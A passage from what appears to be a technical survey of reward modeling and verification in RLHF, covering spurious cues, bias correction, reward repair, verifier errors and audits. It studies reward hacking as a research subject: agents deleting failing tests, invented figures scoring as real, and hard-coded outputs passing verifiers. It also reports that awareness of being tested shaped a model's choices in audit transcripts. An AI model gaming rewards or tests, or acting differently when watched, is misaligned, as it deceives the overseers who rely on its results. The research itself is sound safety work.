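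Both parts of the excess loss measure fit to pooled preferences, not to what anyone values. If every labeler were like Ruth, there would be no cycles, and features that separated every text would bring both parts to zero. Even then, the reward model would give invented laboratory figures the same score as real ones. In the cycle, each group's values may be clear, and a separate reward for each group could represent its ranking. The difficulty comes from using one score for all the groups. A model that predicts every comparison separately could represent the cycle, but someone would still have to decide which answer the chatbot should give.

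### Separating causes from cues

Extra features also give the score head more spurious cues it can rely on, such as length or flattery. Some researchers therefore try to keep only the features that people's judgements depend on. Ng and colleagues treat a text as generated by hidden factors, some of them spurious, and study when data determine the non-spurious factors up to a reversible change of coordinates.

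The first theorem requires a measured stand-in for the spurious factors, such as response length. It assumes that the text determines all the hidden factors, and that any event involving the spurious ones becomes more or less likely when the stand-in changes. The method then recovers the factors that are statistically independent of the stand-in. But if thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness isn't independent of length, so the method discards it along with the padding.

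The second theorem uses differences between labelers instead of a stand-in and keeps the factors that all labelers share, but it requires strong assumptions.

| Assumption | Can preference data meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of some hidden factors, plus noise | Plausibly, since a factor can be any function of the text |
| The distribution of a labeler's rewards determines its parameters | For common kinds of noise, though comparisons reveal only differences in reward |
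| The texts vary along every hidden factor | Not for a rare event that is missing from the data |
| The labelers' weights vary along every factor | Only with at least as many labelers as factors, and InstructGPT had about 40 labelers |
| No fixed linear relation holds among the weights of labelers who use the same factors | Plausibly, in a diverse pool |
| Every labeler's reward depends on every factor that matters | Not if some labelers can't see one of them |
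| No spurious factor influences every labeler | Not if all the labelers take the same shortcut |

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the last two conditions are necessary. Data can't in general reveal a factor that people ignored, and a spurious factor that everyone uses looks the same as a real one. The method also handles disagreement awkwardly, because it discards anything that only some labelers value.

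The experiments cover only the case with a known stand-in. In one, the team paired the phrase "Yes, you are right" with correct answers in training, then weakened that link in the tests. On the worst mix of test cases, their reward model was 63% accurate and an ordinary one 47%. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size during training. There, the team's model was 60% accurate in the worst case and the ordinary one 31%. Random scoring was 49% accurate in both experiments, so the method removed most of the harm from the false cue but left a fairly weak reward model.

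*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that doesn't require a list of cues. It splits a language model's features into two parts, and the score head reads only the first. A second head learns to predict people's choices from the second part, and training adjusts the features to make those predictions fail. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original features from the two parts together, which stops the model from throwing information away.

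Average accuracy on dialogue datasets outside the training distribution rose from 59.7% to 62.3%. The team also added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. This reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy on the matching test sets by 11.4 points on average, but the new model's by only 1.7.

The experiments are encouraging, but the method has no theorem showing that the first part contains the true causes. It may not, because training removes anything that predicts people's choices from the second part, so a false cue that predicts them well has to go into the first. Only the pressure to keep the first part small works against this.

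### Discarding detail on purpose

That pressure is the whole method in an information-bottleneck reward model, which deliberately keeps as little detail as it can. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a compressed representation S of the responses X to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where Y is the labeler's choice and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the choice. The second charges a price β for all other detail. In practice an encoder turns each response into a noisy code, and training penalises codes that stand out from random noise.

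In a helpfulness test using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 judged that the policy trained on this reward beat one trained on an ordinary reward in 58.5% of comparisons and lost in 13.9%. Miao and colleagues also found that responses that exploited the reward lay unusually far from ordinary responses in the compressed space. Penalising that distance during training improved the results slightly further.

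The objective has no term for how much a lost detail matters. Suppose a detail settles the choice in a share p of comparisons, and people split evenly in the rest. Keeping it adds p bits of information about the choices and H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits of other detail, so keeping it improves the objective only if p > β · H(p). This requires β below 0.5 for a detail that settles half of all comparisons, and below about 0.07 for one that settles one in 10,000. As β increases, the details that settle the fewest comparisons are therefore lost first.

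Yang and colleagues report that the bottleneck did badly on mathematics. Its reward model ranked solutions almost as accurately as an ordinary one (66.1% against 67.9%), but training on its reward lowered the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0% on familiar kinds of problem and from 80.0% to 49.9% on others. The predicted reward diverged sharply from the true score during training. This shows that compression doesn't always protect against exploitation, though the result comes from a test of a rival method and doesn't establish that the bottleneck had dropped a needed detail.

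### Features that people supply

Rearranging or compressing the existing features can't restore a distinction they lack, but people can supply it by giving a different kind of judgement.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people how moral each action was and how similar pairs of actions were. A learning program then used fixed similarities between the actions, taken from one of several language models. It learned the moral scores of 25 actions by trying them over 1,000 steps, then had to choose among the other 25.

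Similarities determine how the program generalises. Suppose it has learned that stealing sweets is worth −1, where 0 is neutral. If a new action has a similarity of 0.9 to stealing sweets, the program predicts −0.9 and avoids it. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts −0.1 and may have to try the action to find out its value.

Programs whose similarities were closer to people's earned higher moral scores and took fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the unseen actions. The pattern for scores held across ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, except that the team found no significant benefit on unseen actions for judgements of an action's difficulty. Wynn and colleagues call such alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)". Their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the program learned from averages of their ratings.

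Similarity judgements can restore a distinction that no preference comparison tested, as long as people notice it. But people can't tell two identical laboratory reports apart, and they may overlook the difference that matters between two similar actions. For example, deleting an outdated test on request looks much like deleting a failing test to hide a bug.

A more direct approach is to train the missing feature on labeled examples. An engineer who suspects that a coding agent deletes tests can mark which transcripts contain a deletion, even if no labeler ever compared a deletion with a repair. Adding the trained feature to the reward model's inputs restores the distinction between the two if the transcripts record the deletion, but someone has to suspect that the agent deletes tests before the feature can be trained.

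### Which biases a linear correction removes

Marked examples can also show a developer what to remove. In Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, the researchers wrote pairs of responses that differed in one attribute, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They averaged the reward model's features over each kind of response and took the difference as a direction v of length 1. The correction replaces the features h with

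h − α(v · h)v.

With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along v. The team tested five reward models, including some of the best available.

| Bias | Size before correction | Effect of linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Rank correlation of 0.61 between length and reward in the oldest model | Falls to 0.07 |
| Dislike of uncertainty | Accuracy 22.6% lower on average when the correct answer sounds unsure | Smaller in all five models |
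| Position in a list of options | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions | Significantly smaller in three models |
| Agreement with a user who is wrong | 24% to 63% of questions that the model otherwise gets right | Reduces useful agreement too, or has other costs |
| Preference for one language model's style | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles | No simple linear fix, because style is entangled with content |

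The corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But removing a direction also loses information, because responses that differed only along v now share a cell. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence at full strength, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half of each direction avoided the drop in the second model.

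The contrast between length and flattery makes sense for a score head that computes a weighted sum. Extra length without more content rarely deserves a bonus, so removing the bonus does little harm. But agreement, like deleting a test, is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the head needs a feature that combines agreement with correctness, which subtraction can't create.

### Repairing a reward where it fails

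A developer can also find the missing cases by training a policy and seeing how it behaves. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and add a learned correction g. In each round, the developer trains a policy on the current reward, asks people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and refits g to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy can be a poor one, as long as it differs enough from the trained policy to make the comparisons useful.

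The correction g is fitted by minimising the usual preference loss plus two penalties. The first penalises changes to the scores of runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and penalises raising the better run's score, so that g mostly lowers the worse run's score. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. Both penalties shrink over the rounds, so that g can still correct other kinds of error.

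The team tested the method on simulated traffic, insulin treatment, pandemic policy and a small gardening game. In the pandemic task, the original reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy kept strict rules even when infections were low. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy in all four tasks. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative method did better in any task, and in three tasks the method significantly beat each alternative in at least one round. In the insulin task, however, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

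Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, in the version they tested, the trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The proof assumes error-free judgements of how far each run falls short of the best available actions, and comparisons that cover every run either policy can produce. In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied noisy judgements in place of people.

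This method can recover a distinction missing from the original data, because the policy produces the missing cases. Suppose the original reward counts passing tests, the trained agent deletes the failing test, and the reference agent reports failure. An evaluator who sees the list of changed files prefers the honest report, and g can learn to penalise deletions if the list is also an input to g. If g's only input is whether the tests passed, it can't penalise deletions without also penalising genuine repairs. If the evaluator also sees only that the tests passed, the comparison favours the deletion, and g doesn't learn to penalise it.

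## What verification can and cannot certify

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true reward in their simulations, so they could check whether each repair had worked. A developer with a real reward model has no true reward to compare it with and needs a test instead. Verification is a test which guarantees that every system that passes has a certain property, provided certain assumptions hold. If one of the assumptions is false, a system can pass without the property.

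### A driving test for AI agents

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short set of questions that a person can put to any agent and that only aligned agents answer correctly. They call an agent ε-aligned in an environment if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward is within ε of the best possible. It is exactly aligned if ε is zero.

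Their main theorem covers exact alignment. It assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are best by its own reward. It also assumes that the human's reward and the agent's reward are weighted sums of the same features, and that the tester knows these features. The agent is then exactly aligned if its weights w′ satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best by the human's reward, and every action b that is not. Φ(s, a) lists the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following the human's best policy. The inequalities are strict because an agent whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all actions and may do anything.

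Even a small task has many such inequalities, but most of them follow from the others, and the tester can drop those. Suppose a user of the coding agent gives a weight of 1 to passing tests, −3 to deleting a test and 0.2 to reporting failure. A repair is then worth 1, a report 0.2 and a deletion 1 − 3 = −2, as before. Two questions are enough:

- Does the agent prefer a repair to a report?
- Does it prefer a report to a deletion?

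An agent that answers yes to both must also prefer a repair to a deletion, so it makes the right choice whenever it can pick one of these outcomes for certain. Its weights might be 10, −100 and 9, far from the user's, but the difference doesn't affect any of these choices.

Brown and colleagues found that two questions were also enough for a simulated island, where the agent should walk to a goal and stay out of the water. In a driving simulator, they inferred a simulated person's reward from preferences and used the inferred reward to generate the test questions. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

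Watching an agent act gives a weaker guarantee than asking for its preferences. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester assumes nothing about the policy. An agent that takes the wrong action 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks. After 300 correct actions in one situation, the tester can be fairly confident that the error rate there is below 1%, but learns nothing about other situations. The assumptions of rationality and shared features allow a few answers about preferences to determine how the agent behaves in untested situations.

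### Features the tester does not know about

Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. Suppose the coding agent's reward has a fourth feature, which is 1 if the agent deletes a test that nobody will look at and 0 otherwise. If the test questions describe only deletions that a reviewer will see, the fourth feature is 0 in every option, so its weight doesn't affect the answers. An agent with weights 10, −100, 9 and 200 passes, but its reward for an unnoticed deletion is 10 − 100 + 200 = 110, eleven times its reward for a repair.

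The tester's list of features can be incomplete too. A tester who has never considered that an agent might delete tests would ask only whether it prefers passing tests to reporting failure, and an agent that deletes every failing test would answer correctly.

Brown and colleagues reply that linearity is not very restrictive, because the features can come from a deep network, as they do in a typical reward model. They also cite methods by which a robot detects that its features can't explain a person's input and asks for a new one. These methods work only if the missing feature affects the person's input. Ruth's choices between laboratory reports fit a reward with no feature for invented figures, so the robot wouldn't ask for one.

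Another theorem doesn't require linear features. If the tester can build any environment and inspect the agent's complete policy in it, two environments are enough to determine whether a rational agent is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and the same human reward. The proof uses a lemma that if two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 at every state, an agent that is rational under one loses at most ε under the other. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rewards may differ by no more than 0.05 at any state, which is much stricter than a low average error. The states must also include everything the person cares about. If a single state covers both real and invented figures, the tester can't learn from the two environments how the agent treats the difference.

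### Removing one bias and gaining another

Developers often want to certify something narrower, such as that they have removed a known bias from a reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is also harder than it looks, because biases tend to be correlated and correcting one can lead training to exploit another.

They demonstrated this with a length penalty, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four policies at each setting. Each policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the reward model had 8 billion.

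| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

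A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the length penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already favour confident wording.

The experiment used one small policy and one reward model. It doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. The outcome still counts as substitution by the paper's definition, which compares the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original, on the true reward and on every spurious feature except the one the developer targeted. A spurious feature is one that does not itself affect the true reward.

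| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Some other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The necessary correlations seem to be common. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Correcting for length could therefore also change how often a model flatters its users.

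### Why no audit score is enough

Benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues call the distribution of these cases the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the cases that a policy produces after training on the reward.

"Identifying a Reward Model and Identifying Human Values When the Features Lose Information" defines a broad class of benchmarks: every score that depends only on the joint distribution, over the audit cases, of the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and the measured features of the responses. This class includes ranking accuracy, calibration, correlation with the true reward, and the main scores of RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It also includes the EPIC and STARC distances when they are computed on audit cases.

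Theorem 3.9 of the paper shows that no score in this class can distinguish among successful removal, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four situations with the same audit but different outcomes. Suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured relative to the average. The true reward is the quality, and the reward model adds all three. The developer removes length, so the corrected reward is confidence plus quality. In the audit cases, the three features are uncorrelated.

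Training can start from any of four language models. They differ only in how strongly length is correlated with confidence and with quality in their own responses. The features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and training uses a KL penalty with coefficient β. Rewarding length then also raises any feature that is correlated with length. When the developer removes length from the reward, the average of every other feature therefore changes by

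−(its correlation with length) / β.

The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

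(Lamparth and colleagues use a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall. The negative one here matches their experiment, and the proof works in the same way.)

All four rows have the same rewards and audit cases, so they also have the same audit scores. Knowing the true reward of each audited response doesn't help, because the outcome depends on what the trained policy will write.

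The one exception is when the audit cases are responses from the model that training starts from and the developer knows β. The formula for the optimal policy then gives how much more or less common each response will become, so the developer can reweight the audit cases and estimate the outcome. But the sample will usually miss the very rare responses that, as Fluri and colleagues showed, can dominate the optimal policy.

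The choice of audit cases can also change the correction. In another example from the paper, the original reward includes the square of the length, so the best straight-line estimate of the length bias depends on how long the audited responses are. An audit of unusually short responses gives an estimate of −1.4, and the resulting correction raises the true reward by 0.14. An audit of average-length responses gives an estimate of 1.0, and the correction then lowers the true reward by 0.10.

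Theorem 3.9 proves that an audit can be misleading, but doesn't establish how often this happens. Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't rare. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. They also used five reward models to retest a published method for recalibrating rewards against length. The method appeared to work, since the average size of the correlation between reward and length, over all the responses to a set of prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

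Training, however, compares responses to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses within prompts, and for three of these the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On a set of mathematics problems, picking the response with the highest corrected reward lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the models. The linear correction of Fein and colleagues did better in the same retest, with gains for four of the five reward models.

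### What tests of the trained policy add

Theorem 3.10 shows that a tester can distinguish the outcomes given the policy-induced distributions before and after the correction and a list of the spurious features. Each outcome is defined only by the change in average true reward and the changes in the averages of those features, so the tester can compute these averages and determine which outcome occurred. The result also covers direct preference optimization.

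The theorem nearly restates the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have removed a bias briefly train a policy on the corrected reward, or use that reward to pick the best of several responses. The test should use at least two different starting models, and the results should include changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They should also include the scale of the rewards before and after the correction, since removing a feature usually changes it.

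Of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none had all the evidence needed to certify success. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the trained policy, but their developers did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured the change in true reward for a trained policy. No study in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence.

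A developer who follows all this advice can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel", in the words of Lamparth and colleagues. Training may still have moved the policy towards a feature that nobody tracked. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident when wrong and less confident when right if the two changes cancelled out.

In most real cases, a bigger difficulty is that the theorem assumes the true reward is known. For factual questions, a tester can use accuracy as a stand-in for it. For Ruth's laboratory reports, evaluators would score the trained policy's invented figures as highly as real ones, so the measured change in true reward would be wrong. Testing the trained policy solves the problem of auditing the wrong cases, but it doesn't help when evaluators can't observe what the true reward depends on.

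Such tests also assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic reviewed audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports this figure and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

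### Wrong answers that a verifier accepts

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. But a verifier can accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. Suppose the share of answers that the verifier accepts rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by a third, but accepted answers that are correct fall from 54% to 48% of all answers.

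Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask whether a monitor could detect this from the training record, which they define to include every prompt, answer and verdict as well as the policy's parameters and gradients. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The record is then the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because correctness affects training only through the verifier's verdicts.

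A monitor can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose two programs pass the tests, one by computing the answer and the other by listing the expected outputs. The verdicts are equally consistent with either program being right and the other wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that for any monitor and any accepted answer, some assignment of right and wrong fits all the verdicts and makes the monitor mislabel that answer at least half the time.

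A person who reads the two programs would see at once which is wrong, and a language model probably would too. The proposition still holds, because it covers every assignment that fits the verdicts, however strange. The reader relies on knowing what the task is for, and the verdicts don't contain that information. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents, only an outside assumption can exclude the wrong explanations.

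Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This includes penalties for moving away from a reference policy. An adjustment that helps under one assignment of right and wrong does harm under the assignment that swaps them.

Their remedy is to have someone supply the true labels for some of the accepted answers, and to use these labels to steer training away from accepted errors. They prove that at any given moment this lowers the rate of accepted errors and raises the rate of correct answers, provided the correction outweighs the verifier's pull towards errors. Partial auditing had both effects in experiments that included a language model. But a label directly shows only whether its own answer is correct. Extending it to other answers requires assuming that they resemble the audited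 one in the relevant way.

### The cost of certifying the features

A developer may also want to certify that a representation is adequate, meaning that its information gap is zero. Huang works out how much loss this certification incurs when the tester can't observe the losses. The tester has a finite list of possible environments and knows what each available action would show, and how much loss it would cause, in each of them, but doesn't know which environment is the real one. The tester aims to reach a verdict with an error probability of at most δ while incurring as little total loss as possible.

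When δ is small, the lowest achievable expected loss is about

C · ln(1/δ).

If only one kind of check is available, C is the loss from a single check divided by a KL divergence. The divergence measures how much the check's results in the real environment differ from those it would give in the most similar environment with the opposite verdict.

Suppose the coding agent is in one of two environments. In the first, it never deletes a test, so the features are adequate. In the second, it deletes a test in 5% of passing cases, and the features are inadequate. An inspector can read the list of changed files for a passing case, which adds a delay of 0.1. The inspector catches every deletion but also reports one by mistake in 1% of the other cases, so the rate of reported deletions is 1% in the first environment and about 6% in the second. The divergence is 0.033 if the features are adequate and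 0.058 if they are not. For an error probability of 1%, certifying that the features are adequate takes about 140 inspections, for a total delay of 14. Establishing that they are inadequate takes about 80 inspections, for a total delay of 8.

If the tester can see only that the tests passed, every passing case looks the same in both environments. The divergence is zero, so no number of cases can tell the environments apart. A developer who tries to judge a representation using only the information in it has the same problem.

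Huang also calculates what a decisive outside check is worth before any decisions are made. Suppose that both verdicts are equally likely at the start, and that a wrong one costs r in each of T later decisions. The check is then worth

(T · r / 2) · (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the tester's existing records already separate the two cases. It is 0 if the records look the same either way and 1 if they always settle the matter. With the gap of 0.11 from the earlier example, 1,000 decisions and uninformative records, a decisive check is worth up to 55.

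The loss from certification can exceed the value given by the formula for C. Two environments may require the same verdict and produce the same observations, but differ in which checks cause large losses. The tester then can't know which check to use, and in one of Huang's examples this doubles the loss.

The main restriction is that the guarantee covers only the listed environments. Huang describes the result as model-based, not as a test that works for any learned representation. The certificate also no longer holds if further training changes the mix of cases.

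The table compares what the methods assume and what each leaves open.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it certifies | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference questions (Brown and colleagues) | The agent is rational, and both rewards are linear in known, shared features | The agent acts optimally by the human's reward in one environment | Features missing from the list |
| Complete policies in two constructed environments (Brown and colleagues) | The agent is rational, and the tester knows the human's reward for every state | A loss of at most ε in every environment with those states | Differences that the states leave out |
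| Audit score after removing a bias (Lamparth and colleagues) | The labels on the audit cases are right | Performance on the audit cases | Substitution and overcorrection in the trained policy |
| Comparison of policies trained before and after the correction (Lamparth and colleagues) | The tester can measure the true reward, and the system behaves alike when tested | The average change in true reward and in each tracked feature | Untracked features, and changes that cancel out |
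| Verifier's record (Moya and colleagues) | The verifier accepts every correct answer | The rejected answers are wrong | Which accepted answers are wrong |
| Audited answers (Moya and colleagues) | The auditors' labels are right | The correctness of the audited answers | Errors unlike those in the audit |
| Repeated checks of a representation (Huang) | The real environment is on a known, finite list | Whether the features are adequate, with error probability δ | Environments not on the list, and later changes in the policy |

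## Auditing methods that look for merged distinctions

An audit can find errors, but it can't guarantee that none remain. To find a merged distinction, auditors must show that the reward model treats two cases alike even though they differ in value. An ordinary benchmark can reveal this only if someone thought to include both cases.

### Measuring what the features lose

The most direct test compares the best decisions possible given the full case with the best decisions possible given only the features. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) applies this test to a controller, a program that chooses whether a language model should ask for more information, decline a request or assist. The controller receives only a few features of the model's internal state. If it chooses badly, the features may lack the necessary information,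 the rules it can use may be too simple, or training may have produced a poor one.

Four average losses separate these causes. The table gives them for a controller with 16 features of Qwen2.5, a small language model, on 96 cases. Another model scored the responses, and losses range from 0 to 1.

| Decision-maker | Average loss | Increase | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice with the full case | 0.338 | | |
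| Best possible rule on the 16 features | 0.398 | 0.060 | Missing information |
| Best rule of a simple linear kind | 0.444 | 0.047 | Restricted rules |
| The rule that training produced | 0.466 | 0.022 | Imperfect fitting |

The first increase is the information gap, the only part that requires different features to reduce. Letting the rule use combinations of two features reduced the loss due to restricted rules to 0.007. In a separate comparison, fitting on 144 cases instead of 16 reduced the loss due to imperfect fitting from 0.130 to zero.

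### Cases that agree in pairs but not as a group

An auditor might look for merged distinctions by checking whether one decision is best for two cases from the same cell. Li and Shen show that this check can miss a conflict. Suppose three requests have the same features and the following losses.

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

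Asking is a best decision for requests 1 and 2, assisting for 1 and 3, and declining for 2 and 3. Any two requests therefore share a best decision, but each decision fails for one of the three. Choosing among the decisions at random with equal probabilities gives an expected loss of 1/3 on every request, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

Li and Shen prove that the smallest group of cases in conflict never has more members than there are decisions to choose from. With three decisions, an auditor has to check pairs and triples. If the only decisions are to accept or reject a coding agent's work, pairs are enough. If each case has only one best decision, pairs are also enough to find every departure from the best decisions, because any conflict then includes two cases whose best decisions differ.

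It is unclear how often pairwise checks fail in practice. Li and Shen constructed the losses in this example, and the one candidate they found among natural-language requests did not hold up when they repeated the test.

### An audit with human ratings

Li and Shen had people judge the responses of SmolLM2, another small language model. Each case had a situation, the relevant evidence and a policy on what the model was allowed to do. The controller's inputs were the policy and two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. They trained two autoencoders to see whether the result depended on the training run.

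The model generated five responses for each of the three decisions in each case, and Li and Shen selected one without regard to its automatic score. Two people rated the 528 selected responses for safety, compliance with the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality, and the team combined the ratings into a loss.

| Cases | Information gap, first autoencoder | Information gap, second autoencoder |
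|---|---|---|
| 96 cases from policy areas not used to choose the features | 0.1166 | 0.1082 |
| 80 cases, including some from areas used to choose the features | 0.0345 | 0.0353 |

In one pair of cases, a request for an accessible meeting and a referral had the same policy and features as a request involving fabricated supporting documents. Assisting was best for the first, with a loss of 0, and declining was best for the second, with a loss of 0.1. The best single decision for both was to decline, which raised the average loss from 0.05 to 0.3125. Li and Shen chose this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but isn't independent evidence of it.

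The gaps don't show where the information was lost. The language model may never have represented it, the autoencoder may have dropped it, or it may be in one of the thousands of features that the controller didn't receive. Two on/off features have four combinations, enough to indicate which of three decisions is best, so the problem was which features the controller received and not only how few.

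Noisy ratings can also distort the measured gap. Suppose all three decisions were equally good for every request, and the ratings differed only by chance. Picking the decision with the lowest loss for each request would still appear to beat any shared decision, so the calculation would show a gap even though the features had lost nothing. Li and Shen acknowledge that choosing the minimum of noisy scores can change the apparent gap, and that their confidence intervals don't account for errors in the ratings.

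This was an audit of a controller, and applying the method to a reward model would be an extension. An auditor would need people to rate each decision after seeing the complete case, and would then group the cases by the features the reward model reads. But in a large model nearly every text has its own features, so each group would contain one case and the gap would be zero. The auditor could round the features, or allow only decision rules as simple as the reward model's score head. With the second approach, two nearly merged cases would show up as a loss from restricting the rules.

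### Pairs that differ in one respect

A test that takes less work uses minimally different pairs. To look for merging, the auditor changes something that matters, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the score changes. To look for the opposite error, the auditor changes only the wording and checks that the score stays about the same.

Liu, Chen and colleagues study the opposite error in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. They start with two responses that a reward model ranks correctly and find the words that the scores are most sensitive to. GPT-4o then rewrites those words without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the ranking flips. In a simpler test, they add a warning to the better response and an assurance to the worse one. For example, a reward model preferred the right date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence until they added a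 warning that the right answer might be misleading and a note that the wrong one was "helpful and safe".

They then trained classifiers to detect such altered pairs from the reward model's internal state. On paraphrases of Anthropic's harmlessness data, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a classifier using the raw internal state was 50.9% accurate, about the same as guessing, while one using sparse autoencoder features was 94.6% accurate. The autoencoder computes its features from the same internal state, so it can't have added information about the responses. Failing to find a distinction in the raw state therefore doesn't show that the model has lost it.

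The weakness of all such pairs is that somebody has to decide what counts as a change in value. GPT-4o may alter the meaning of a response while paraphrasing it, and adding a warning that an answer may be harmful arguably changes the answer. To test for merging, the auditor also has to know which difference to put into the pair.

### Using the reward model to find its own errors

Searching automatically can turn up errors that nobody would have thought to write down. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a method called REFORM that uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search. To find good responses that score too low, it starts with a language model trained to write responses people prefer. At each step, it takes the k most likely next tokens and picks the token v that minimises

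r(x, y + v) − α · log π(v | x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response so far, r is the reward and π is the language model's policy. The first part of the formula favours tokens that lower the reward. The second favours likely tokens, which keeps the response fluent, and α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, and the response so far is "It's". The next token could be "dangerous", with a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1.0, or "DANGEROUS", with a probability of 0.1 and a reward of −0.5. If α is 0.5, the formula gives 1.26 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The search picks the lower value, so it continues with "DANGEROUS". If the finished refusal scores below a response that people rejected, the search has found an error.

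REFORM searches for bad responses that score too high by training a second language model on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the reward.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random changes and with prompts based on known attributes of the data. REFORM found both bad responses with high scores and good ones with low scores, while the alternatives found only the bad ones with high scores. REFORM also generated examples that exploited a weakness in handling multiple languages in reward models based on Qwen, but not in those based on Mistral. It found this weakness without a list of attributes that identified it in advance.

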